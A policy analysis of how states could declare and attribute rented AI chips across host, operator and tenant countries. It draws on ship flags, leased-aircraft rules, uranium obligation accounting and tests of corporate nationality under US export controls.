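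Singapore was more cautious. Two of its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They also said they did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to break other countries' export laws.

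Singapore has its own complaint about American cooperation. In February 2025 it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected false declarations about servers. The minister Josephine Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore did not realise until around June that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore then asked for American help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro, which had provided very little.

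Malaysia had started work on its own disclosure law before the rule appeared. On 12 November, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Data centers would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import, among other things. The Digital Ministry expects to present a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

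The planned disclosure covers only GPUs under American export controls, so it would omit a cluster of Huawei chips that are not under those controls. That scope makes sense for enforcing American rules but would leave a gap in a national count of AI compute. According to The Jakarta Post, Johari said the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and would collect customer information under the new requirements. If the final law includes that customer reporting, Malaysia would have some of the information it needs to notify other states of large foreign tenancies. A disclosure limited to electricity and imported GPUs would not identify the tenants.

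Malaysian ministers have said they will cooperate with the United States. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg "we will comply". The government has promised to tell data centers not to host or serve companies that Washington has blacklisted. It planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

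Malaysia lacks the records to do much more. On 1 December, Johari told parliament that his government had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules without proper records of the chips' customers. Under the rule, suppliers and operators send their reports and licence applications to BIS, so the American government may soon know more than Malaysia's about who uses the chips in Johor.

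## Which state should answer for rented compute?

The state where the chips are located should declare them and report who rents them, because it is the only state that can send an inspector into the building. But a host government has little power over a tenant's headquarters abroad, and it can no longer track the trained model once the tenant has downloaded it. The operator's home state and the tenant's home state can each cover part of what the host misses.

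Without an agreed rule, governments could easily count the same chips several times or not at all. In the earlier example, a company from state O owns and operates a data center in state H with 20,000 H100s, and rents 16,000 of them to a company from state T. H might declare the 20,000 chips on its territory, O the 20,000 that its company owns, and T the 16,000 that its company uses. The declarations would total 56,000. But if H counted only chips that its own companies use, O only chips on its own territory, and T only chips that its companies own, all three could truthfully declare zero (assuming no company from H rents the other 4,000).

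International law has dealt with similar problems for ships, leased aircraft and uranium. Nobody appears to have proposed any of these systems as a model for rented AI compute, so the applications below are untested. The closest work, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, concerns jurisdiction over operators and includes a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. The paper points out that a state can claim authority over what its own companies do abroad, so operators could keep records and enforce rules for their home governments. This gives O some power over the data center in H, but it does not settle whether O or H should count the chips.

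### Ships and the flag state

A ship on the high seas is outside every state's territory, so responsibility for it must rest on something else. The Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) makes a state responsible through registration. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and, with few exceptions, gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. A ship may not change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience cannot claim either nationality, and other states may treat it as having none.

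Article 94 lists what the flag state must do in return. It has to keep a register of its ships, though it may leave out very small ones. It must have a qualified surveyor inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, hold inquiries into serious accidents, and make sure that the officers are qualified. A state with clear grounds to believe that a foreign ship is not under proper control can report the facts to the flag state, which then has to investigate.

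Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state, but does not define it. According to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a page from the UN's shipping agency, the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not use the requirement to challenge a registration's validity. A state can therefore run an open registry, which accepts ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. Panama and Liberia are well-known examples.

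Open registries earn fees from each ship, and owners can choose among them, so a registry that inspects strictly risks losing business. *UNCLOS and Flag States* (2021), by the campaign group Human Rights at Sea, argues that many flag states ignore Article 94. The legal textbook *Ship Registration* also finds that enforcing flag states' responsibilities "presents considerable difficulties". Some of the largest open registries have good inspection records, so an open registry can control its ships well, but whether it does depends on its own choices.

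Chartering further separates the flag from the people who use the ship. Under a bareboat charter, an owner leases out a ship without a crew. A 1986 United Nations convention on ship registration, which has never entered into force, defines the lessee as having full possession and control of the ship, including the right to appoint the master and crew. Many countries let the lessee fly their flag during the charter while the ownership and mortgages stay on another country's register. Looking up the owner may then reveal nothing about who is sailing the ship.

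Suppose the operator in H could choose a flag for its data center. It might choose O or state F, which has low fees and few checks. If it chose F, F would declare 20,000 chips that its officials had never seen. If F stayed outside the agreement and H declared only data centers under its own flag, nobody would count the chips. A rule modeled on bareboat charters would move 16,000 of them to T's declaration for 180 days and then back, although only H could check that they existed. The flags would have to change every week if the tenants did.

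The main reason ships need flags, that they sail outside any state's territory, also doesn't apply to data centers, which always stand on some state's territory. A partial exception is the "digital embassy", which the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* describes as an arrangement that lets a state run critical digital functions on trusted infrastructure outside its territory. Estonia keeps copies of government data at a site in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. A framework from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain would require a log of the host state's requests for access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. If a host state cannot enter a site, the state that uses the site should declare the chips there, because the host cannot verify them.

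Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* uses the phrase "flags of convenience" for countries such as Singapore and Estonia that attract AI start-ups with low taxes and light regulation. The phrase there refers to where companies are based, but a similar problem could arise with tenants. A tenant can copy its code and latest checkpoint to another provider within hours, while an operator cannot easily move a finished data center. A host state that required less information from tenants than its neighbours did could therefore attract those who wanted secrecy. This is a reason for all host states to collect the same information.

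Several maritime rules would still be useful in an agreement on compute. Each chip should appear in only one state's total, as a ship has only one flag. Small clusters could be exempt, like small ships. A duty for H to investigate problems reported by another state would also help, particularly if H had to tell that state what it found, which Article 94 does not require.

### Leased aircraft and Article 83 bis

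Civil aircraft also have the nationality of the state that registers them, and only one state at a time can validly do so. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, that state is responsible for much of an aircraft's safety. This worked well when airlines flew their own planes at home. But if a Brazilian airline leases a plane registered in Ireland, Irish officials remain responsible for it, even though it may never land there. Learmount wrote in the trade press that cross-border leasing had become a "regulatory nightmare".

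ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted an amendment in 1980 to deal with this. Article 83 bis applies when an operator whose principal place of business is in another member state leases or charters an aircraft. The state of registry can then agree to transfer all or some of four duties to the operator's state:

- making sure that the aircraft follows the rules of the air
- licensing its radio equipment
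- certifying that it is airworthy
- licensing its crew

The state of registry is no longer responsible for the duties it transfers. But other member states do not have to recognise the change until the two governments have registered their agreement with ICAO and it has become public, or until one of them has informed the other states directly. An inspector at an airport in a third country can therefore find out which government to ask about the aircraft. The amendment was not controversial, but it only entered into force in 1997 because 98 states had to ratify it.

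In aviation, which state is responsible for a leased aircraft depends largely on who provides the crew. Under a dry lease, the customer gets only the aircraft and operates it with its own crew, while under a wet lease the lessor also supplies the crew and normally remains the operator. Bentley (2026), writing for an aviation training company, gives the dry lease as the typical case in which responsibility falls between two states. ICAO's operating standards rely on the operator's state, while the original convention relied on the state of registry. Turkey's leasing rules have made a dry lease between a Turkish and a foreign operator valid only if the two states conclude an Article 83 bis agreement.

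Cloud services fall into similar categories. Renting bare metal or virtual machines is like a dry lease, because the tenant's engineers choose and operate the software. A managed training platform is closer to a wet lease, because the customer chooses what model to train while the provider's staff keep the system working. API access is more like buying a plane ticket.

This comparison helps identify who can answer questions about a training run. On a managed platform, the provider schedules the jobs and can describe them in some detail, while on bare metal often only the tenant can. But it is a poor guide to which rentals states should report, because if they exempted "wet" rentals, a developer could train a new model without attracting attention by letting the provider run its software.

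The comparison also fails because a leased aircraft usually flies to the customer's country, where inspectors can board it, while the 16,000 chips never leave H. It would make no sense for H to transfer the job of counting or inspecting them to T. T could take over only work it can do at the tenant's offices, such as asking what the model is for, checking the developer's safety tests and finding out where copies of the weights have gone.

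If H is treated as the state of registry, the 20,000 chips stay in its declaration whatever H and T agree. This avoids double counting, and it avoids gaps because every duty remains with H until another state accepts it. Being the owner's home state gives O no role in this system, so its power over the data center would come only from its authority over the operator.

Trust between the governments is a bigger obstacle. H would have to believe that T's officials would question their own company properly and report honestly. Two allies might agree to this, but the United States would be unlikely to accept Beijing's assurances about a Tencent tenancy in Texas. In aviation, commercial interests encourage transfers. *Aircraft Repossession Under Leasing Arrangements Pursuant to Article 83bis Chicago Convention* explains that companies often use the transfer scheme to arrange leases in countries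 where lessors and lenders would otherwise hesitate to do business. A cloud operator has less to gain from a transfer, since its chips stay in its own building.

Diplomats also could not negotiate a separate agreement for every short tenancy. A data center with 20 foreign tenants that change every week has 1,040 tenancies a year. Two governments could sign a single agreement and update a list of tenancies, but 50 member states would still need up to 1,225 agreements to cover every pair. A common rule in the main treaty would be simpler, perhaps with T's duties starting automatically for very large tenancies.

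### Mixed uranium and obligation accounting

Uranium often passes through several countries on its way to a reactor. *Appendix C*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium and might have it converted in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. At several of these stages, plants mix it with uranium from elsewhere, and nobody can then separate the atoms by origin.

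Australia sells uranium only on conditions, including a ban on military use. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, applies that ban inside the United States and extends it to naval propulsion and depleted-uranium munitions. "Obligated" means that a supplier's conditions apply to the material. Inspectors cannot follow individual atoms, so they keep accounts of how much material is under each country's conditions.

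Two principles govern these accounts. Under the principle of equivalence, if Australian-obligated uranium can no longer be identified after mixing, an equal quantity of the mixture becomes Australian-obligated. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins. The replacement cannot be of lower quality, so natural uranium cannot replace enriched uranium. Under the principle of proportionality, when a plant processes a mixture, the Australian-obligated share of the product equals the Australian-obligated share of the input.

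Suppose a plant mixes 300 tonnes of Australian-obligated natural uranium with 700 tonnes that carry no supplier's conditions, and enrichment produces 120 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium and 880 tonnes of depleted uranium. Australia's share is 30 per cent of each, or 36 tonnes of the reactor-grade uranium and 264 tonnes of the depleted uranium. Australia's conditions therefore apply to the depleted uranium as well. At the end of 2020, 140,687 tonnes of depleted uranium around the world were Australian-obligated, according to DFAT's *Output 1.3*.

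Nuclear material can be subject to several countries' conditions at once. Obligations can also come from equipment, as training slides from the Department of Energy explain, so a country that supplied equipment may have a claim on what that equipment produces. The NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes* has a single code for material obligated to Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom (the European Union's nuclear body) that also comes under the conditions on centrifuges at the LES enrichment plant. *Foreign Obligations* (Martyn, 2013) describes how the American system keeps a balance for each code, which rises when material arrives and falls when it leaves. Partner countries receive annual reports from the system.

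Companies can even exchange obligations without moving any uranium. If one facility has obligated material and another has at least as much unobligated material of the same type, they can swap which material carries the obligation. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 817 such exchanges, 802 of them by facilities with NRC licences, most of which are private companies. Australia requires the material to be in the same category and contain the same amount of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use, according to Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*. Australia must also consent to each exchange between countries.

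These swaps caused a dispute in 1988. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German company Nukem had used them to avoid asking for the consent Australia required before its uranium could be enriched above 20 per cent. The Australian minister, John Kerin, replied that after an exchange the highly enriched uranium was under American safeguards, while an equivalent amount remained under Australian ones. Friends of the Earth Sydney argued that Australian atoms could still end up in the French and British weapons programmes, which the authorities denied. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because obligation accounting protects a quantity of material and cannot show where particular atoms went.

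### What the uranium rules would do with chips

Suppose O's government banned military use of 12,000 of the 20,000 chips when it allowed their export to H. The other 8,000 have no conditions, and the operator runs all 20,000 as one pool. Since 60 per cent of the pool is obligated, proportionality would make 9,600 of T's 16,000 chips obligated and leave 6,400 free for military work. But the operator could swap the labels so that T got all 8,000 unobligated chips. T could then use 1,600 more chips for military work, although O's accounts would still show 12,000 chips under its ban.

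That may be acceptable if O only wants to guarantee that a certain amount of compute is used peacefully, but it defeats the purpose if O wants to keep a particular company or army from getting more compute. Conditions that depend on who the user is, such as the American controls on Chinese tenants, therefore need a record of which tenant has which machines.

Operators can usually keep such a record, because chips have serial numbers and a large tenant normally gets dedicated servers. Nuclear accountants rely on equivalence because atoms are indistinguishable. For compute, equivalence would be useful mainly in shared pools, where scheduling software keeps moving jobs between machines. It would need the same ban on substituting lower-quality hardware, because 12,000 old chips with slow links are not equivalent to 12,000 H100s in a single cluster.

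Chips are also easier to account for than uranium, because an inspector can count them exactly. Critics told an Australian parliamentary committee that the margins of error in industrial-scale uranium accounting might hide enough material for a nuclear weapon. Even if the declared number of chips at the data center in H were wrong by 1 per cent, the missing 200 chips would be far too few for a frontier training run.

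However, the accounts could not extend to the trained model, because a tenant can copy its model without limit, whereas each kilogram of uranium can be in only one place. Suppose T's company does 60 per cent of the training in H and the rest at home. Proportionality would put 60 per cent of the model under H's conditions, but nobody can set aside 60 per cent of a model's weights. States could instead apply every contributing country's conditions to the whole model, as the NRC's combined codes do for uranium. A developer that used chips in five countries might then have to satisfy all five governments, even one that supplied only a small fraction of the compute.

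For the chips themselves, a ledger with several labels works well. In the example, it would show the following:

| | Day before the tenancy | Day 90 | Day 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in H | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Operated by a company from O | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Under O's ban on military use | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Rented to a company from T | 0 | 16,000 | 0 |

Only the top row would count towards the world total. The other rows describe the same chips, and would let O and T see their connection to the data center without adding to that total.

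This system is also the only one of the three that could handle weekly changes of tenant. A data center with 1,040 tenancies a year would have more changes of tenant than all the exchanges of obligations GAO counted in the United States, but most of the ledger could come from operators' billing records. Each entry might resemble a facility's request to exchange obligations, which must state the date, quantity, type of material, existing obligations and purpose (NRC, 2022). Facilities need approval before the exchange, however, and waiting for approval would be too slow for ordinary cloud customers.

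### Dividing the work between H, O and T

An agreement could combine the ledger with a division of duties like the one in Article 83 bis. H would declare the chips and every large tenancy, inspect the site and keep the power to order a shutdown. O would require its company to keep accurate records, which H could compare with what it found during inspection. T would question the tenant about the purpose of the training and the later use of the model. The agreement would need a common test for which state is T, since a developer's headquarters, parent company and engineers can all be in different countries.

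Article 109 of the Law of the Sea Convention is a precedent for involving more than one state. It allows five kinds of state to prosecute unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas, including the ship's flag state, the broadcaster's home state and any state where people can receive the programmes. The drafters evidently thought that flag states alone would not stop pirate radio, which affected people on shore. A model trained in H can likewise have most of its effects elsewhere, which supports giving other states information about the tenancy, though not a right to prosecute.

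For T, Article 139 is a better model. It makes states responsible for ensuring that their companies, including those that the state or its nationals effectively control, follow the convention's rules when mining the international seabed. A state that sponsors a company is not liable for damage if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply. T could have a similar duty to take reasonable steps, such as requiring its companies to report large rentals abroad, and would not automatically be at fault if a company lied.

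The host state, H, may object that it would have to do most of the work. Malaysia, for example, still lacks the records it would need. But a host state gains tax revenue and investment from its data centers, and it can require operators to pay for the record-keeping. A government that cannot find out who uses a 20-megawatt data center on its territory would have trouble complying with any agreement on AI compute.

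The greater difficulty is that some states will not join. If H is outside the agreement, O could declare the chips that its companies operate there, and if O is outside too, T could declare the chips that its companies rent. Following this order would avoid counting any chip twice. However, the evidence would get weaker at each step. H can let inspectors open the racks, and O can demand the operator's records, but T may have only the tenant's own report of how many chips it rents. This weakness would matter most if T were the state whose AI development most worried the others.

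## What decides the nationality of a compute customer?

For a company that rents thousands of chips, the best single test of nationality is where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This gives one answer for most companies, and each government can usually apply it to its own. It works less well for joint ventures, companies that have moved, and teams of individuals, so states that agreed to report large tenancies would need extra rules for those customers.

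ByteDance's nationality as a compute customer depends on the test used. Its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Beijing. ByteDance has said that global institutional investors own about 60 per cent of it, its founder about 20 per cent and its employees the rest. If a Singapore subsidiary leased chips in Malaysia and engineers in five countries used them, governments could argue for attributing the lease to the Cayman Islands, China, Singapore or several other states.

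### Incorporation and headquarters

A company's place of incorporation is the state under whose law it was formed. The International Court of Justice relied on this test in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. Barcelona Traction supplied electricity in Spain but was incorporated in Canada, and Belgium said that Belgians owned most of its shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The Court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1, holding that the right to protect a company normally belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The test has no ownership threshold, so the size of the Belgian shareholding made no difference.

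One of the Court's reasons also applies to compute. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so letting every shareholder's state bring claims would cause confusion. If a tenant's nationality depended on its shareholders, a day's stock trading could change it. The place of incorporation rarely changes, and anyone can look it up in a company register.

But founders can incorporate almost anywhere. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies too, so a treaty that used the parent's place of incorporation would attribute most of the large Chinese leases to the Cayman Islands. BIS treats incorporation only as a clue. It advises chip sellers to check whether a customer was founded after, for example, October 2022, when the United States introduced its main chip controls on China, because a newer company may exist to get around them.

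Headquarters are harder to fake if the law defines them well. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court looked for a company's "nerve center", where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. An office used only for board meetings does not count. The test has no numerical threshold, so a judge has to look at the facts of each case. A developer whose chief executive and research managers worked in Beijing would still have its headquarters there if it rented an office in Singapore.

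A subsidiary can have its own real headquarters and still take orders from a parent abroad. The October 2023 control on chip buyers therefore also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that this is meant to stop companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

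### Ownership and control

The US Treasury's 50 percent rule is the best-known ownership test. If people or companies under its blocking sanctions together own at least half of another company, directly or indirectly, the sanctions generally apply to that company too, even if it is not listed itself. BIS copied the rule in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), which extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to any foreign company they own at least 50 percent of. Until then, a listed company could avoid the restrictions by setting up a legally separate subsidiary abroad, and BIS had to add such subsidiaries to the list one at a time.

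Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B. Under the Treasury's guidance, B falls under the rule even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter, because A counts as restricted in full and owns half of B. BIS calculates indirect ownership the same way, according to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025). If the listed company owned 49 per cent of A instead, neither A nor B would fall under the rule, even if A owned all of B.

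The stakes of several listed owners are also added together. If one owner holds 40 per cent of a company and another holds 10 per cent, the company is subject to the stricter of the two owners' terms, even if those terms come from the owner with the smaller stake, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains.

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule's requirements will return after that date unless the Bureau acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

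Both 50 per cent rules start from a list of named owners and do not determine anyone's nationality. A nationality test based on shares also needs a second test to decide which country each owner belongs to. Anthropic's September 2025 policy on access to its models combines a share test with a headquarters test. It excludes any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China. The policy applies wherever the customer operates, but it is a private company's sales condition and does not cover chip rental.

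Control means the power to decide what a company does, and an investor with a small stake can have it through board seats, special voting shares or a contract. American rules on screening foreign investment define control without a percentage. A control test reflects real power better than a count of shares, but two governments could easily disagree about whether the same shareholder agreement gives an investor control. In its Affiliates Rule, BIS avoided that problem by treating a large minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that requires further checks.

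Anti-money-laundering checks extend to the individuals behind a company. The Treasury's customer rule requires American banks to identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule for cloud companies used the same percentage. European Union registers of beneficial owners also record each owner's nationality and country of residence, so a government could base a test on where the owners live. However, a company can have four such owners in four countries, while a large listed company may have none. Under such a test, a company's nationality would also change if its founder moved to Dubai, even if nothing else about the company did.

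The remaining test is the location of the people who log in. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act uses this test alongside the customer's nationality and sets no minimum number of users. An operator can check network addresses without asking the customer, although users can disguise them. The result can change whenever a user travels, and a company with engineers in six countries would have six nationalities under this test.

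### The two questions in the November 2026 rule

Under the American rule on remote access, the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the customer checks must look for ownership and control. The wording that Holland & Knight quote sets no minimum share for those checks. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the checks as even broader, covering any "other involvement".

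Suppose a Chinese group turns its AI laboratory into a separate company with real headquarters in Singapore, and keeps 45 per cent of the shares. The customer checks would reveal the stake, but a 45 per cent shareholder is not necessarily a parent, so the operator might be able to rent the new company 16,000 chips without a licence. Conversely, the licence requirement would apply to a German carmaker's subsidiary because it has its own headquarters in Shanghai, even though an ownership check would trace it to Germany.

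Holland & Knight think the note on customer checks broadens the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. If they are right, the Chinese group in the first example could count as the ultimate parent because it can outvote scattered small shareholders. Alternatively, ownership may only be evidence that helps suppliers identify the parent. BIS's older due-diligence guidance supports this second reading, since BIS tells sellers there to examine a customer's ownership structure "to determine" where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The second reading also better explains why the licence requirement and the note use different words.

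The difference may matter less in practice than in court. A supplier that learns of a 45 per cent Chinese stake has to decide whether this makes the customer Chinese, and faces penalties if BIS disagrees. It is safer to refuse the sale or apply for a licence, so some companies that do not meet the headquarters test will probably still have trouble renting chips.

### Five customers

The tests can be compared using five hypothetical customers. For the ownership tests, a company belongs to the state where it is headquartered and an individual to the state where they live.

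- **The subsidiary** is a Singapore company with its headquarters there. A group with headquarters in Shenzhen owns all of it. The group's founder lives in China and owns 30 per cent of the group.
- **The relocated start-up** began in Beijing. Its two founders have moved to Singapore with the senior managers and put a new Singapore company at the top. They own 40 per cent each, and a Chinese fund owns 20 per cent. Most of the engineers are still in Beijing.
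- **The joint venture** is a German company with headquarters in Munich. A German and a Chinese carmaker own half each and appoint equal numbers of directors. Neither carmaker has a shareholder with 25 per cent.
- **The fund-owned company** is a Dutch company with headquarters in London. Five funds own 20 per cent each. Two are Chinese, and the others are American, British and Emirati. None of them can direct the company alone.
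- **The university team** works for a public university in Switzerland, which signs the contract. Its members are Swiss, Indian, Chinese and Brazilian, and some of them log in while visiting their home countries.

| Test | Subsidiary | Relocated start-up | Joint venture | Fund-owned company | University team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Singapore | Germany | Netherlands | Switzerland |
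| Headquarters | Singapore | Singapore | Germany | Britain | Switzerland |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | China | Singapore | No single parent | Britain (no parent above it) | Switzerland |
| Ownership of 50 per cent or more | China | Singapore | Germany and China | None | No shareholders |
| Control | China | Singapore | Shared | None | Switzerland |
| Residence of owners with 25 per cent or more | China | Singapore | None | None | None |
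| Location of users | China and Singapore | Mostly China | Germany | Britain | Four states |
| Does the November 2026 licence test apply? | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Would the customer checks find Chinese ownership? | Yes, 100 per cent | Yes, 20 per cent | Yes, 50 per cent | Yes, 40 per cent | No |

The American tests in the last two rows give very different results. The licence requirement clearly applies to one of the five customers, while the checks reveal Chinese owners behind four.

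The Affiliates Rule's threshold of "at least" 50 per cent would give the joint venture two home states, while Anthropic's threshold of "more than" 50 per cent would give it none. Two is better for a declaration of compute, and naming two home states for a tenant in the ledger described earlier does not count any chip twice.

The fund-owned company could count as Chinese under the ownership test if a third Chinese investor bought out the British fund, even though the same managers would still be training the same model in London. The location of its headquarters is a better guide to which government can question those managers.

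The start-up is the hardest case because it is now Singaporean by nearly every test, but most of its programmers still live under Chinese law. A company's former home state may also continue to claim authority over it after it moves. Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment.

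A treaty could reasonably accept a company's move to another country if its senior managers really move, because the new home state can then summon them and inspect their records. Refusing to recognise any move would permanently tie a company to its founders' origins. But a company might also move mainly to change its nationality before renting a large cluster. To address this, states could list a tenant's former headquarters alongside the present one for, say, two years. Other governments would then know about the company's link to its former home state without having to prove why it moved.

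### A test that every state can apply to its own companies

A government that imposes a control unilaterally only has to decide whether a customer belongs to one of the countries that worry it. The United States can define those countries with its own list, change the list when it likes, and treat doubtful customers as if they belonged to a listed country. The list does not have to concern AI. In 2023, Country Group D:5 included Cyprus, an EU member, as well as Iran and North Korea, according to Mondaq's summary of that year's chip rules.

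China would not sign a treaty that required reports only on Chinese tenants, so the treaty has to assign every customer a home state, including American and European customers. If Microsoft rents tens of thousands of chips in Norway, Norway would have to report an American tenant, just as Malaysia would report a Chinese one. No party should be able to suspend the nationality test on its own, as the United States did with the Affiliates Rule, which it suspended in exchange for rare earths within six weeks of issuing it.

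Taxation provides a good model. In 2015 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a standard under which multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million report their income and taxes for each country where they operate. The ultimate parent normally files the report with its own tax authority, which shares it with other participating governments. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted such rules, including China, Singapore and the United States. The standard does not designate any country as an adversary, and each government mainly collects reports from its own companies. The ultimate parent is identified through consolidated accounts, in which a parent must combine its finances with those of every company it controls.

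Consolidated accounts would be useful for compute too, because auditors have already examined who controls whom. The accounts also include companies that a parent controls without owning shares. For example, Alibaba's Cayman parent controls some of its businesses in China through contracts and includes them in its accounts, whereas a count of shares could miss them.

A treaty could then apply the following rules in order:

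1. If a parent includes the tenant in its consolidated accounts, the tenant's home state is where the highest such parent has its real headquarters.
2. If two or more owners share control equally, each owner's home state counts.
3. If the tenant has no parent, its own real headquarters decide.
4. If the tenant is an individual, the country of residence decides.

These rules would make the subsidiary Chinese, the start-up Singaporean, the joint venture German and Chinese, the fund-owned company British and the university team Swiss. The treaty would also have to define the status of territories such as Hong Kong, Macau and the Cayman Islands, since current American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China but name Macau separately.

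The main weakness is that some private companies do not publish accounts, and a government may be unwilling to correct a company that hides its parent. The host state could require the tenant's ownership records before letting a large tenancy start. American suppliers' monthly reports to BIS must already name the ultimate parents of the companies that receive chips, so it is not unusual for a large company to provide this information. The declaration could also list minority stakes of 25 per cent or more without changing the tenant's home state. It would include the 45 per cent stake in the former AI laboratory but not the Chinese fund's 20 per cent of the relocated start-up.

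### Individuals and small customers

A test based on citizenship or logins could classify the Swiss university's rented cluster as partly Chinese because one doctoral student comes from Shanghai. The university could avoid the paperwork by leaving her out of the project. Deemed-export rules, which depend on the nationality of individuals, have already caused similar problems. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department found that, in its export-control checks, the company had demanded foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents, whom the export rules treat like citizens.

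It would be better to look only at the institution that signs the contract and decides what the chips are used for, which would make the student's nationality irrelevant to the declaration. One person's passport is weak evidence of whom a project serves, and although she could send the trained model home, so could a Swiss colleague. If the cluster were doing work for a university in Shanghai, the declaration should name that university as a user, whatever passports the team held.

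Small companies face a different problem, the cost of proving who owns them. BIS admitted in the Affiliates Rule that investigating ownership may take more time and money than checking names against a list, especially when a company is privately held. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects checks on "any data center customers", in National Law Review's (2026) wording, so a two-person start-up that rents eight chips has to answer the same question about foreign owners as Tencent does. BIS has a reason to ask small customers, since they appear to count together towards the threshold.

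A treaty could spare most small customers from full ownership checks by applying its threshold to each tenant. If it used the American figure of about 758 H100s, an operator with 20,000 H100s would need full ownership records for at most 26 tenants at any one time. But a large group could stay below the threshold by renting through ten subsidiaries, so the operator would still have to ask small corporate customers to name their ultimate parent, and add up the compute rented by customers with the same parent. Customers can answer that question in a minute when they open an account, and the operator could wait to demand evidence until a group's total exceeded the threshold.

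## Do inference, fine-tuning and API access count as transfers?

Renting chips to train, fine-tune or run a model should count as a transfer of compute if the customer decides which model the chips work on. Sending requests to a model that another company chooses and runs normally should not count. A rule that covered only training would produce fewer reports, but it would miss much of what AI developers do with their chips.

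### What each use leaves the customer with

A customer gets the most from remote access by training a model from scratch, because its engineers write or choose the training code, hold the weights throughout, and can run the finished model elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning usually follows this first stage. The model repeatedly attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and software or another model scores each attempt. The training code then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. A customer that does this on rented machines chooses the tasks and the scoring, and keeps the improved model.

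Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller scale, often starting from weights that another developer has published. A customer who fine-tunes a model on rented machines keeps the modified weights. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, but the developer trains the model and keeps the modified weights, so the customer can use the new version only while the developer allows it.

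A customer that runs its own model on rented chips keeps the weights and the outputs when the rental ends, but can no longer run as many copies of the model. A customer that uses another company's model through an API keeps only the outputs.

| Use | Who decides which model the chips train or run | Who holds the weights | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Customer | Customer | A new model |
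| Reinforcement learning on its own model | Customer | Customer | An improved model |
| Fine-tuning on rented machines | Customer | Customer | A modified model |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Developer | Developer | Outputs |
| Running its own model | Customer | Customer | Outputs, and the model it brought |
| Calling another company's model | Developer | Developer | Outputs |

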